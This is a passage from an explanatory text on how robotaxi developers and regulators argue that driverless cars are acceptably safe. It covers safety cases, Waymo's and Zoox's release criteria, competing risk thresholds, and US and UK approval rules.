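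Insurers have to quantify this uncertainty to price coverage in a new city. Jang's pricing model uses a Bayesian method to blend each city's own record with the combined record of the others. The weight on a city's own record was between 0.12 and 0.46, so even after millions of miles the estimates drew mostly on other cities. The model can also give more weight to cities with similar roads and traffic, but Jang calculates that detecting the benefit would require about twelve cities. For cities with no record, the first version gave ranges spanning several orders of magnitude. Jang narrowed them by assuming that cities differ less from one another, but data from four cities are barely enough to test that assumption.

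A fleet entering a new city has to drive about 14 million miles there without a serious crash before the rule of three shows that it is doing better than human drivers, given a benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. The decision to carry the first passengers therefore has to rest on evidence other than the fleet's record in that city.

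## The safety case: arguing from evidence to a decision to deploy

A robotaxi company entering a new city has hazard analyses, detector tests, simulations, track results and a crash record from other places. Someone has to judge whether this evidence shows that the vehicle is safe enough to release. The usual tool is a safety case, a structured argument from the evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument is needed because even a large body of evidence can be irrelevant to the claim. For example, a team can't tell how a vehicle handles pedestrian crossings from ten million simulated miles in which nobody crosses the road.

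### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a true or false statement about the system, such as "the vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as a test report. Lee and colleagues describe the argument as the rule that links the evidence to the claim. The argument is easy to leave out, but even if a test report shows that a detector misses only 1 pedestrian in 500, the argument must also cover what the car does with each detection and why the remaining misses are tolerable. Context and assumptions limit the claim. Context specifies where the claim applies and what its words mean, and an assumption is something the argument relies on without supporting it.

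Engineers often draw the whole structure as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Astah's *Model Elements in GSN* lists the symbols. A goal is a claim, and a solution is a reference to evidence. A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and a justification gives the reason for a choice, such as the choice of strategy.

Here is a small branch for an imaginary robotaxi, with invented numbers:

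- **Goal 1:** The vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings.
- **Context:** Marked crossings without traffic lights, on streets with a 30 mph limit, by day and night, without snow or ice. "Yields" means that the pedestrian does not have to stop, hurry or step back.
- **Assumption:** Nobody enters a crossing faster than 3 metres per second.
- **Strategy:** Argue separately about each step from seeing a pedestrian to stopping, then check the whole vehicle on the road.
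- **Goal 2:** The vehicle detects anyone in view on or beside the crossing from 40 metres away. *Solution:* miss rates on 50,000 images, broken down by distance, lighting and type of person.
- **Goal 3:** It correctly predicts who is about to cross. *Solution:* 2,000 recorded encounters in Phoenix, comparing each prediction with what the person did.
- **Goal 4:** It can stop within 40 metres. *Solution:* braking tests on dry and wet tarmac.
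- **Goal 5:** The complete vehicle yields in ordinary traffic. *Solution:* 3,000 encounters on public roads without a failure.

At 30 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 29 metres, so goal 4 appears to be met with some margin. The road evidence for goal 5 is weaker than it looks, because by the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a failure to yield show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A fleet that meets 20,000 pedestrians at crossings every day could still fail to yield to about 20 of them.

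### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim could be false, or why the evidence for it might not count. "The testing may be inadequate" is too vague to act on. The branch above has at least six defeaters that a team could act on:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The 50,000 images contain nobody in a wheelchair. | Evidence for goal 2 | Collect such images and report their miss rate separately |
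| People in Boston step out sooner than people in Phoenix. | Evidence for goal 3 | Record encounters in Boston before carrying passengers there |
| Wet leaves cut braking to 2 m/s², so the car needs 52 metres. | Goal 4 | Drive at 20 mph on streets covered in leaves |
| A runner enters the crossing at 5 metres per second. | The assumption | Raise the assumed speed and repeat the tests |
| A parked bus hides the crossing until the car is 15 metres away. | The strategy | Add a goal that the car slows for a crossing it can't fully see |
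| The 3,000 encounters took place before the latest software update. | Evidence for goal 5 | Repeat them with the new software |

The parked bus weakens the argument most. It can hide a pedestrian from the sensors, and the strategy left out pedestrians the sensors can't see, so goals 2, 3 and 4 can all be true while goal 1 is false. A reviewer who only compared each solution with its own goal would miss this, and the 3,000 encounters may not have included a bus parked where it hid a pedestrian.

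Each answer gives reviewers something new to attack. If the team says the car slows down for hidden crossings, reviewers can ask how it identifies a crossing when the bus hides the sign as well. A team that runs out of answers can narrow the claim, for instance by keeping the car off streets with bus stops beside crossings. It can also leave the defeater open and report it to whoever approves the release. Engineers can record these disputes in the tree itself, using symbols in the current version of the notation, the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). The online guide *Dialectic Extension* illustrates how a "counter goal" challenges another element, which engineers can then mark as defeated.

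### What UL 4600 requires and leaves open

A company that claims to follow UL 4600 must have a safety case. The third and current edition of the standard, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added driverless trucks. The safety case must cover everything that safety depends on, including the vehicle, infrastructure, support services and maintenance.

Much of the standard consists of prompts, which are things a team must consider, such as misleading sensor data, biased training data and inaccurate simulation models. The extract that GlobalSpec publishes includes a situation few teams would think of on their own, in which several injured people at a building's exits are calling driverless cars to take them to urgent care. The lists are not exhaustive, and UL calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

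The first edition (Underwriters Laboratories, 2020) left out pass/fail criteria, acceptable levels of risk, requirements for road testing and the ethics of releasing a product. Two companies could therefore both conform while accepting very different injury rates. That flexibility is reasonable in a standard for many kinds of machine, but it means that a company can conform by addressing the standard's prompts without showing that the resulting risk is low.

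Conformity requires a self-audit and an independent assessment. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the independent assessor may be a company employee, though Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. There is no special certificate, and a company need not announce that it has passed, so the only people who know of the assessor's approval may be, in Koopman's words, "the people in the room".

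The standard could soon matter more in American law. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes it, says the proposed BUILD America 250 Act would require makers of driverless trucks to have a safety case showing that the trucks are at least as safe as trucks without automated driving. The bill would set a safety threshold, which UL 4600 does not, but someone would still have to decide how to measure whether a truck meets it.

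### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has described in unusual detail how it uses evidence to decide on approval. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria that the company reviews before it releases a new combination of software, vehicle and service area. Each criterion is also a branch of Waymo's safety case.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced each cause that exceeded its risk target |
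| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car responds to other road users' actions, compared with the model driver NIEON |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
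| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or holds up traffic |
| Rules of the road | How well the car obeys traffic law in test scenarios and on the road |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, using results from all the criteria |
| High severity | How the car performs in scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
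| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with every relevant bug, rating each by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed known risks above "very low" and resolved them on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring of the fleet finds new dangers and leads to action, including suspending service |

Some criteria concern the company's work more than the car's driving. For example, a team can complete its hazard analysis without knowing how often the car will crash. Other criteria overlap on purpose. A weakness in how the car handles cyclists might show up in collision tests, predicted crash rates and traffic violations, and the separate criterion for vulnerable road users brings those results together.

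Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve methods. Each method has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then decides whether to approve the release. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after seeing a disappointing result. No criterion formally outranks the others, and a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, though Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked releases.

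The board can also approve a release with limits. It can exclude dense fog, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's mileage or allow more miles in the cities that Waymo understands best. Suppose a new release might cause as many as 0.2 serious crashes per million miles. Capping the fleet at 1 million miles until the next review would keep the expected number of serious crashes to at most 0.2. Such limits are sensible because they reduce the possible harm while the company gathers the evidence it lacks.

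Waymo does not publish the targets in its approval criteria, so outsiders know that it compares predicted collisions with a human benchmark, but not whether a release has to be 10 or 80 percent better to pass. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which measures to use.

### Adding up the risk

Favarò and colleagues defend this reliance on judgement by saying that a fully quantitative total of risks from so many different sources is "not currently achievable". Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, does calculate such a total. It published its method in August 2026, the week it began charging passengers in Las Vegas, and CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* reprints the company's account.

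Zoox estimates how many miles its robotaxis will drive per collision, per injury and per death. The estimate covers the driving software, the vehicle's hardware and the company's operations, including mistakes by remote assistants and faults in their tools. Miles per event cannot be added directly, so the calculation has to use rates. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Source of risk | Miles per injury | Injuries per million miles |
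|---|---|---|
| Driving software | 4 million | 0.25 |
| Vehicle hardware | 20 million | 0.05 |
| Operations | 10 million | 0.10 |
| Total | 2.5 million | 0.40 |

Before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, Zoox updates the total and compares it with a target. The target comes from human crash data, adjusted for the speeds of the roads its robotaxis use.

Calculating a total helps a company decide what to improve. In the example, halving the hardware risk lowers the overall rate only to 0.375, while halving the software risk lowers it to 0.275. It also requires the company to estimate risks that are easy to ignore, such as a remote assistant approving the wrong route. But that estimate may be little better than a guess. If the true operations rate were three times as high, the total would be 0.60 instead of 0.40, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

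An unidentified hazard adds nothing to the total. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) reported that three weeks before Zoox published its method, it recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because one had failed to detect heavy smoke and driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. NHTSA's recall report covers software on the road since April, so if Zoox followed its own procedure, that software had passed its safety clearance. Two years before the recall, Koopman and Widen had already described a similar hazard, a robotaxi driving toward a burning building.

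Zoox acknowledges that its total is not enough alone. It separately tests rare collision-avoidance scenarios, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as an ordinary human driver. It also follows ISO 26262 and tracks traffic violations and near misses. The robotaxi has a doer/checker design too, with a collision checker that uses its own perception. Waymo also predicts collision rates, as one of its twelve criteria. The main difference is that Zoox includes hardware and operations in the same total, whereas Waymo has a committee weigh them.

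Waymo's approach works well for harms that are hard to express as crashes, such as blocking an ambulance, and keeps a bad result in one area visible. However, outsiders cannot reconstruct the decision, and a committee under commercial pressure could find reasons to dismiss a warning. Zoox's total is harder to dispute once the target is fixed, but it could let good driving offset poor hardware, or fewer injuries to passengers offset more injuries to cyclists. Combining a total with separate limits for each type of harm would avoid much of this trade-off.

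Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president responsible for system design, told Axios that 3 million miles of real driving gave the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions (Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026)). That confidence may be justified for minor collisions. At the human crash rates Waymo uses, 3 million miles would produce about 11 injury crashes, which is enough for a rough comparison, but fewer than one of them would cause a serious injury. At the national death rate, the expected number of deaths is about 0.04. Zoox's prediction for deaths therefore still depends almost entirely on simulation and analysis.

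Like Waymo, Zoox withholds the most important numbers. It aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers but doesn't define "significantly", and it doesn't publish a current safety estimate for its fleet. No regulator has supplied these numbers either. When NHTSA exempted Zoox from rules requiring human controls, it judged that the vehicle was as safe as one that met those rules. According to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, the agency still wants to make sure the automated driving works properly and has not yet written federal standards for it.

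### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

Neither company's criteria cover passengers' driving instructions in much detail. SimLingo, the driving vision-language-action model (VLA), accepts instructions in ordinary language, so Yu and colleagues built part of a safety case for how the car responds to them. They began with a conventional hazard analysis and added "safe events", meaning instructions that the car should follow. Then they wrote two reusable GSN patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Engineers fill in the details for situations such as intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing.

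Both patterns are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. An instruction such as "reverse" may be safe in an empty car park and deadly with a child behind the car, so Yu and colleagues conclude that someone has to label instructions as safe or dangerous in each context. A real car would also have to recognise the context, and SimLingo's only sensor is a camera. If its network fails to detect the child, that one error could defeat both safeguards, because the car could accept the instruction and then carry it out.

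The context attached to the top goal places SimLingo in CARLA, a driving simulator in which pedestrians and other vehicles behave randomly. The claim that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe" therefore does not extend to a real street. Part of the reason for accepting safe instructions is also specific to the simulator, where a car collects penalty points if it fails to reach its destination. Yu and colleagues leave several problems to later work, namely ambiguous instructions, deliberate attempts to mislead the model, conflicting inputs and the handling of uncertainty. A passenger who gives an unclear instruction such as "go round him", for example, raises at least two of these problems. The patterns are a useful list of what a developer would have to prove, but they don't yet support putting such a car on the road.

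### Who checks the argument

Developers usually write their own safety cases, and they want to release the product. Nancy Leveson, one of the developers of STPA, has warned that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, as Favarò and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. Engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. The developers of SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system, may have shown this bias unintentionally when they verified its limit on consecutive misses against a looser figure than the one they had written. A reviewer trying to prove them wrong would probably have objected.

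Waymo tries to create some of that opposition inside the company. Safety specialists who did not develop its evaluation methods write the safety case, the methods' owners check that it describes them correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This should catch honest mistakes, but it offers less protection when the whole company wants to meet a launch date, because everyone involved works for Waymo. Lee and colleagues propose giving the job to government bodies or accredited outside firms. Outsiders know less about the system, so it is probably best to use both internal and outside reviewers, and to let the outside reviewers add defeaters that the company must answer.

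Reviewers also have no reliable way to calculate how confident they should be in the conclusion. Suppose a claim depends on 20 smaller claims, and experts are 95 percent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. If all the doubts have one shared source, such as uncertainty about whether the simulator is accurate, the chance is 95 percent. Real safety cases have both shared and separate doubts, and most of the individual confidence figures would be matters of opinion. In practice people mostly use judgement, and a literature review described in *Security Assurance Cases* (2020) found that studies usually assessed safety evidence qualitatively.

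Measurements from the road can show that a safety claim was overconfident. The crossing example implies fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 encounters. If the fleet then fails nine times in its next 3,000 encounters, the claim is almost certainly false, because a fleet that met it would fail nine or more times less than 1 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues recommend linking claims to live measurements for this reason. The method works well for failures that happen often enough to count, but poorly for deaths because they are too rare.

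Secrecy makes all of these checks harder. Companies tend to publish the framework of a safety case but not the evidence. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) explains the structure of its argument, and Favarò and colleagues call their 2023 account of Waymo's approach a methods paper, not a results paper. Outsiders can see whether a framework mentions pedestrians but not how many the detector misses. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their designs and avoid helping attackers, but those reasons don't apply to most targets and results, which they could publish without explaining how their software works. SMIRK's developers released their failure counts, so outsiders can check their conclusions.

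### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Little evidence exists on whether writing a safety case prevents accidents. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) cites work by Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli, who found no conclusive evidence and expected safety cases to help digital health only alongside far-reaching structural changes. Serious accidents are rare in the industries that use safety cases. Companies also often change their management and testing when they adopt safety cases, so even a clear fall in accidents would be hard to attribute to the safety case itself.

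A company can complete a safety case without looking seriously for danger, as happened with Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was riddled with errors. The official inquiry found that the people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway, which is a form of confirmation bias. Sceptics can cite the Nimrod as evidence against safety cases, but one disaster doesn't show that they are useless, since nobody can count the accidents that good ones prevented.

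Research on security cases, which apply the same method to cyberattacks, has a similar gap. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) reports that researchers mostly created and validated their own examples, with little involvement from industry. Researchers who test their own methods this way are less likely to discover the drawbacks.

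Researchers could learn more without waiting for accidents by planting ten known flaws, such as the missing wheelchair users, in a set of test results and giving the results to two groups of experienced reviewers. Both groups would receive the ordinary test reports, and one would also receive a structured safety case. Comparing how many flaws each group found would at least test whether the structure helps people notice them.

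## What counts as acceptably safe, and who decides

A safety case can show that a robotaxi meets its developer's target, but not that the target is right. If a company allows 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, a reviewer can check the evidence that its fleet meets that limit and still ask why the limit isn't 0.05, or whether it matters who gets hurt. Engineers, regulators and critics use at least five different tests of acceptable safety, and a fleet can pass one by a wide margin and fail another.

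### Judging each hazard separately

The car industry usually defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk (AUR). ISO 26262 describes unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", but doesn't specify who decides what those concepts are. In practice, according to Koopman and Widen, engineers list the hazards, reduce the risk from each one to a reasonable level, and then treat the vehicle as safe.

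People can act on a danger before crash statistics are available. For example, one manufacturer had to recall driving software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, without anyone having to prove that the software had raised the overall crash rate.

The weakness is that many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose a robotaxi has 500 known hazards, and engineers have reduced each to one serious crash per billion miles. Together they cause 0.5 serious crashes per million miles, more than twice the human benchmark of 0.21. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require engineers to add the risks up. UL 4600 recommends doing so but sets no limit on the total.

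A fleet can be dangerous without any particular defect. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old, with quick reflexes and poor judgement. The roads could become much more dangerous, yet there might be no specific fault to justify a recall.

### Comparing the machine with a human driver

Positive risk balance (PRB) avoids that problem by counting all the harm. It requires that the machine cause no more harm than the human activity it replaces. A German government ethics commission proposed this for automated driving in 2017, alongside other restrictions, such as a ban on choosing crash victims by personal characteristics. The argument for PRB is that if a robotaxi kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do, keeping it off the road means more deaths.

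The result of a positive risk balance (PRB) comparison depends on which human drivers and roads a company chooses. In a 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office accused Tesla of using weak and misleading analysis to claim that its driver-assistance software is far safer than human driving. The main objection to PRB is that it ignores who gets hurt.

A stricter standard compares the automated system with a careful and competent driver instead of an average one. British courts already judge human drivers by this standard. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes a numerical model of such a driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 to start braking. A car at 60 km/h travels about 19 metres before the braking starts. The automated system should avoid any crash that the modelled driver could avoid.

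Like Waymo's model driver NIEON, this model covers reactions but not foresight. The broader idea of a careful driver includes both but is hard to quantify. Careful people also crash occasionally, and the standard doesn't specify an acceptable crash rate. Applying it strictly to every incident could lead to a ban on a fleet that prevents most injuries but sometimes does something no careful person would, such as stopping abruptly for a plastic bag.

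### As low as reasonably practicable

British workplace safety law uses another test, which requires the people responsible to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must adopt each safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm it would prevent.

Suppose a robotaxi drives 300,000 miles in its lifetime, and a $3,000 sensor would prevent one serious crash per 10 million miles. The sensor would prevent 0.03 crashes per car, or one crash for every $100,000 spent, so the company should clearly fit it. If another $3,000 sensor would prevent only one serious crash per 5 billion miles, preventing each crash would cost $50 million, and the company could justify leaving it out.

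ALARP keeps up the pressure to improve after a fleet has overtaken human drivers, which PRB does not. A fleet that was already 80 percent safer would still need the first sensor. But ALARP alone would also allow a robotaxi three times as deadly as a human driver if every remaining improvement cost too much. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore adds an upper limit, a risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. (With about 40,000 deaths a year among some 340 million people, American road traffic as a whole is slightly over that limit.)

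### Koopman's eight constraints

Koopman argues that no single measure is enough, because a single number lets a good result in one area pay for a bad one elsewhere. He proposes a set of constraints that a fleet must meet all at once:

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles |
| Defensive driving | Avoiding crashes as well as a competent commercial driver would |
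| No risk transfer | No substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall |
| Road rules | Obeying traffic law unless the circumstances justify an exception |
| Non-negligence | No behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence |
| Standards | Conforming to the industry's safety and security standards |
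| Transport system | No increase in harm per head of population, for example from drawing passengers away from safer buses and trains |

Each constraint has a threshold, and once a fleet meets it, further improvement is optional. Koopman takes this approach from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing". It differs from ALARP in that a fleet that met all eight thresholds could go ahead even if its engineers knew how to make it safer.

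Waymo's cars show why the choice of test matters. They have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, including crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so they appear to meet the first constraint for injuries and show no sign of shifting risk onto those groups. But Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reported that California barred them from freeways in November 2026 after several had driven into active construction zones. That seems to be a failure of the fourth constraint that injury totals would not have revealed.

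Li and colleagues report an automotive panel's view that safe driving sometimes requires breaking a road rule, for instance by crossing a double yellow line to get around a hazard. The panel wanted developers to disclose which rules their cars may break and when. Disclosure would help regulators distinguish a car that crosses a line to avoid a cyclist from one that rolls through stop signs to save time.

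Waymo agrees that aggregate measures, such as injury rates, are not enough. Favarò and colleagues call the choice between these measures and judgements of behaviour in single events a "false choice", and the company uses both. Its disagreement with Koopman is about trade-offs. Waymo's Safety Board weighs its twelve criteria together, whereas under Koopman's approach a fleet that fails any one constraint is unacceptable.

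### The case for deploying early

Requiring machines to meet every constraint could keep useful ones off the road. In their 2017 report *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate how many deaths such caution might cause. They modeled 500 scenarios of how quickly driverless cars might arrive, spread and improve. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average American driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

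Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that introducing the vehicles early could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Waiting did not save lives in the long term under any of the conditions Kalra and Groves explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

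The initial 10 percent improvement in safety can't account for most of this benefit. Replacing every human driver in the country with cars that are 10 percent safer would save about 4,000 lives a year, or 120,000 over 30 years. The larger totals depend on early deployment making the cars improve and spread faster. That is plausible, since developers learn from real traffic, but they may learn nearly as much from a few thousand cars as from a few million. So deploying the cars early could be right even if expanding quickly isn't.

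The argument also depends on the public continuing to tolerate the cars while they improve. Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere within weeks of one crash that it handled badly. Allowing barely adequate cars on the road makes such a setback more likely, and a setback could cancel much of the gain.

The dispute has also changed since 2017. Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would satisfy even the policy that waits for 75 percent, at least for injuries. For a fleet like that, the dispute is less about how much safer the average must be than about which failures people should refuse to accept regardless of the average.

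### Ten thousand children

Koopman uses a thought experiment to show that a lower total isn't enough. Every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight, and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But every one of the 10,000 is a child in a school crossing, hit by a car that was speeding and had just run a red light. He expects that the public would see 10,000 dead schoolchildren rather than 30,000 saved lives, and thinks there would be good reason for that. (He stresses that he doesn't expect anything like this to happen.)

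The example shows that total deaths alone can't settle the question. The fleet easily achieves a positive risk balance, yet hardly anyone would be content to leave it unchanged. The example doesn't show that banning the fleet would be right, because a ban would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year, and some of those killed would also be children.

The dilemma also combines several objections, which makes it hard to tell which one explains our reaction. The victims are children, they get nothing from the ride, the cars break the law, and a single pattern accounts for every death. That pattern makes the dilemma easier to escape, because the operator could have the cars drive slowly past schools, or keep them away altogether, and still save most of the 10,000. The reasonable response is to insist on the repair and to stop operating the cars near schools until it works.

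In another, harder example from Koopman, robotaxi passengers face no risk of death, but the risk to pedestrians triples. Cars killed 7,522 pedestrians in the United States in 2022, so the new figure would be about 22,600, though total deaths would still fall by more than 40 percent. There is no obvious fix, and people who can't afford the ride would face three times the danger so that others could travel safely. Unlike most patients who accept the risk of a medical treatment, they would not get the benefit.

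Front airbags saved thousands of lives in the United States, but in the 1990s they also killed more than a hundred children, many of them in minor crashes they would otherwise have survived. Regulators kept airbags because they reduced total deaths, but treated the child deaths as a problem that had to be fixed. They told parents to put children in the back seat and let manufacturers fit less forceful airbags. This seems a good model for robotaxis.

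### What a veto costs

The harm from a delay depends mostly on the size of the fleet. In the school-crossing example, 30,000 more people die each year without the autonomous cars. Waymo's much smaller fleet drives about 200 million miles a year at its mid-2026 pace. Waymo's figures imply about 620 more injury crashes if people drove those miles instead. At the national death rate, there would be about 2.5 deaths over that distance with human drivers, so a fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths would save about two lives a year.

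Those injuries matter, and a pause would also delay any improvements that would have come from more driving. Still, regulators can be strict without doing much harm while fleets are small, and they can often restrict a particular road or time of day instead of stopping the whole service. If they wait until robotaxis do most of the country's driving, a pause could cause tens of thousands of deaths a year, and leaving a dangerous pattern in place could cause as many.

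It is less clear that all eight constraints deserve a veto. Conforming to an industry standard is evidence of safety, so a company that provides equally good evidence in another way has not made anyone less safe. A robotaxi company also can't control how many people stop taking the bus, and extra trips benefit the people who make them. A city can manage the added traffic with road charges or better buses, without treating each robotaxi as unsafe.

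The constraint on risk transfer also has a statistical problem. Suppose a regulator checks 40 groups of road users with a test that wrongly flags a harmless difference 5 percent of the time. About two groups will appear to face a higher risk even if the fleet has made none of them less safe. The regulator would need to choose the groups in advance and decide how large an increase counts. With those details settled, firm limits on additional risk to bystanders and on reckless driving seem justified.

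### What the public will accept

One way to choose safety thresholds is to ask the people who will share the road. In a 2019 paper, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from human-driven or self-driving cars. To be equally acceptable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

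Four times as safe means 75 percent fewer deaths, so the public's lower demand is close to the stricter policy that Kalra and Groves warned against. On American roads, four to five times as safe would mean 8,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. A hundred times as safe would mean about 400, which no developer could demonstrate before deployment.

These answers are a weak basis for a numerical limit. People find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and many consider themselves better than the average driver, so a car that beats the average may still seem to them less safe than their own driving. Opinions may also change with experience. Koopman cites an early 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA in which a majority of Americans were afraid of self-driving vehicles, though few of them could have ridden in one.

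Surveys are more useful for finding out what people object to. Koopman thinks companies have mistaken public fear for ignorance that education will fix. People who have seen a robotaxi block a fire engine may understand the crash statistics and still object to robotaxis getting in the way.

### How the United States approves a car

No American regulator has made any of these five tests a condition for putting a driverless car on the road. NHTSA issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors, but it has no standard for how well the software must drive. Carmakers certify their own vehicles. The agency can investigate afterwards, and it can force a recall but cannot require approval before launch, as its former acting head Ann Carlson explained in Insurance Journal (2025).

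When Tesla was preparing its robotaxi service in 2025, NHTSA could do little more than ask questions. In a letter quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, the agency asked how Tesla would determine whether the system had achieved "acceptably safe behavioral competency". This left Tesla to define "acceptably safe" and to provide the evidence that its system met that definition.

Tesla's Cybercab has since tested how far self-certification can go. The two-seat car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that it met every applicable federal standard, then began commercial service with it in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an examination the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Among other things, the agency is examining how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to the car.

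The brake standard looks the hardest for Tesla to meet, because it requires a foot control. A week after the launch, the agency sent Tesla 21 questions to answer under oath, according to Rivers's *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026). One is whether Tesla certified the car with temporary controls and then removed them, which could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment. The penalty for missing or false answers is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026).

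Tesla replied by an extended deadline of 30 October and asked NHTSA to keep its answers confidential. UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* says the public can read only a 30-page guide for emergency crews, which doesn't explain how the car meets the brake standard. NHTSA's chief counsel will decide whether Tesla must release more. The company may have good reasons to protect its test methods, but it could explain, without revealing much, how a car with no pedal meets the standard's pedal requirements.

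By early November NHTSA had not found that the Cybercab broke any standard, and the fleet kept growing. By 17 November, 773 Cybercabs were registered in Texas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers. Tesla had also started taking orders from selected private buyers, International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026) reported.

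A company can instead ask for an exemption. Zoox first tried to certify its own robotaxi in 2022, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), but later sought an exemption that limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year. Companies that self-certify face no such limit. Zoox's petition, which NHTSA (2026) published for comment, covered parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, wipers and rear visibility.

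NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving, and The Next Web reported that the agency expected to adopt the change by the end of 2026. Tesla may therefore have acted a few months before the rule changes. NHTSA says the existing standards remain in force until it adopts the change.

Neither the old equipment rules nor the new ones test whether the car stops for a child, although removing outdated rules makes sense. EVwire reports that NHTSA is separately developing performance requirements for driving behaviour. In Congress, the proposed BUILD America 250 Act would require safety cases only for driverless trucks, while the SELF DRIVE Act, a 2026 House bill, would require them for automated vehicles more generally and raise the limit on exempted vehicles.

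### State permits

American states have traditionally licensed drivers while the federal government regulated vehicles. A robotaxi's driver is part of the vehicle, so state permits now fill some of the gap that federal rules leave. California requires permits for testing and commercial service, and its Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or suspend them, as it did with Cruise in 2023. Since 2026 Texas has also required authorisation for commercial driverless service, but the state relies largely on companies' own declarations that they meet its conditions.

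A self-driving car company can face a demanding review in one state and mostly paperwork in the next. State officials can respond to local problems faster than a federal rulemaking could, but few states have the staff to examine a neural network's test results. With a federal minimum for driving performance, each state would not have to develop its own standard from scratch, and states could still decide where and when the cars may operate.

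### Approval before use in Britain and under UN rules

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before anyone can use it as a self-driving vehicle. It must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. Ministers must publish a statement of principles for judging whether a vehicle drives safely. The Act requires these principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety in Great Britain overall. These aims correspond to two of the five tests.

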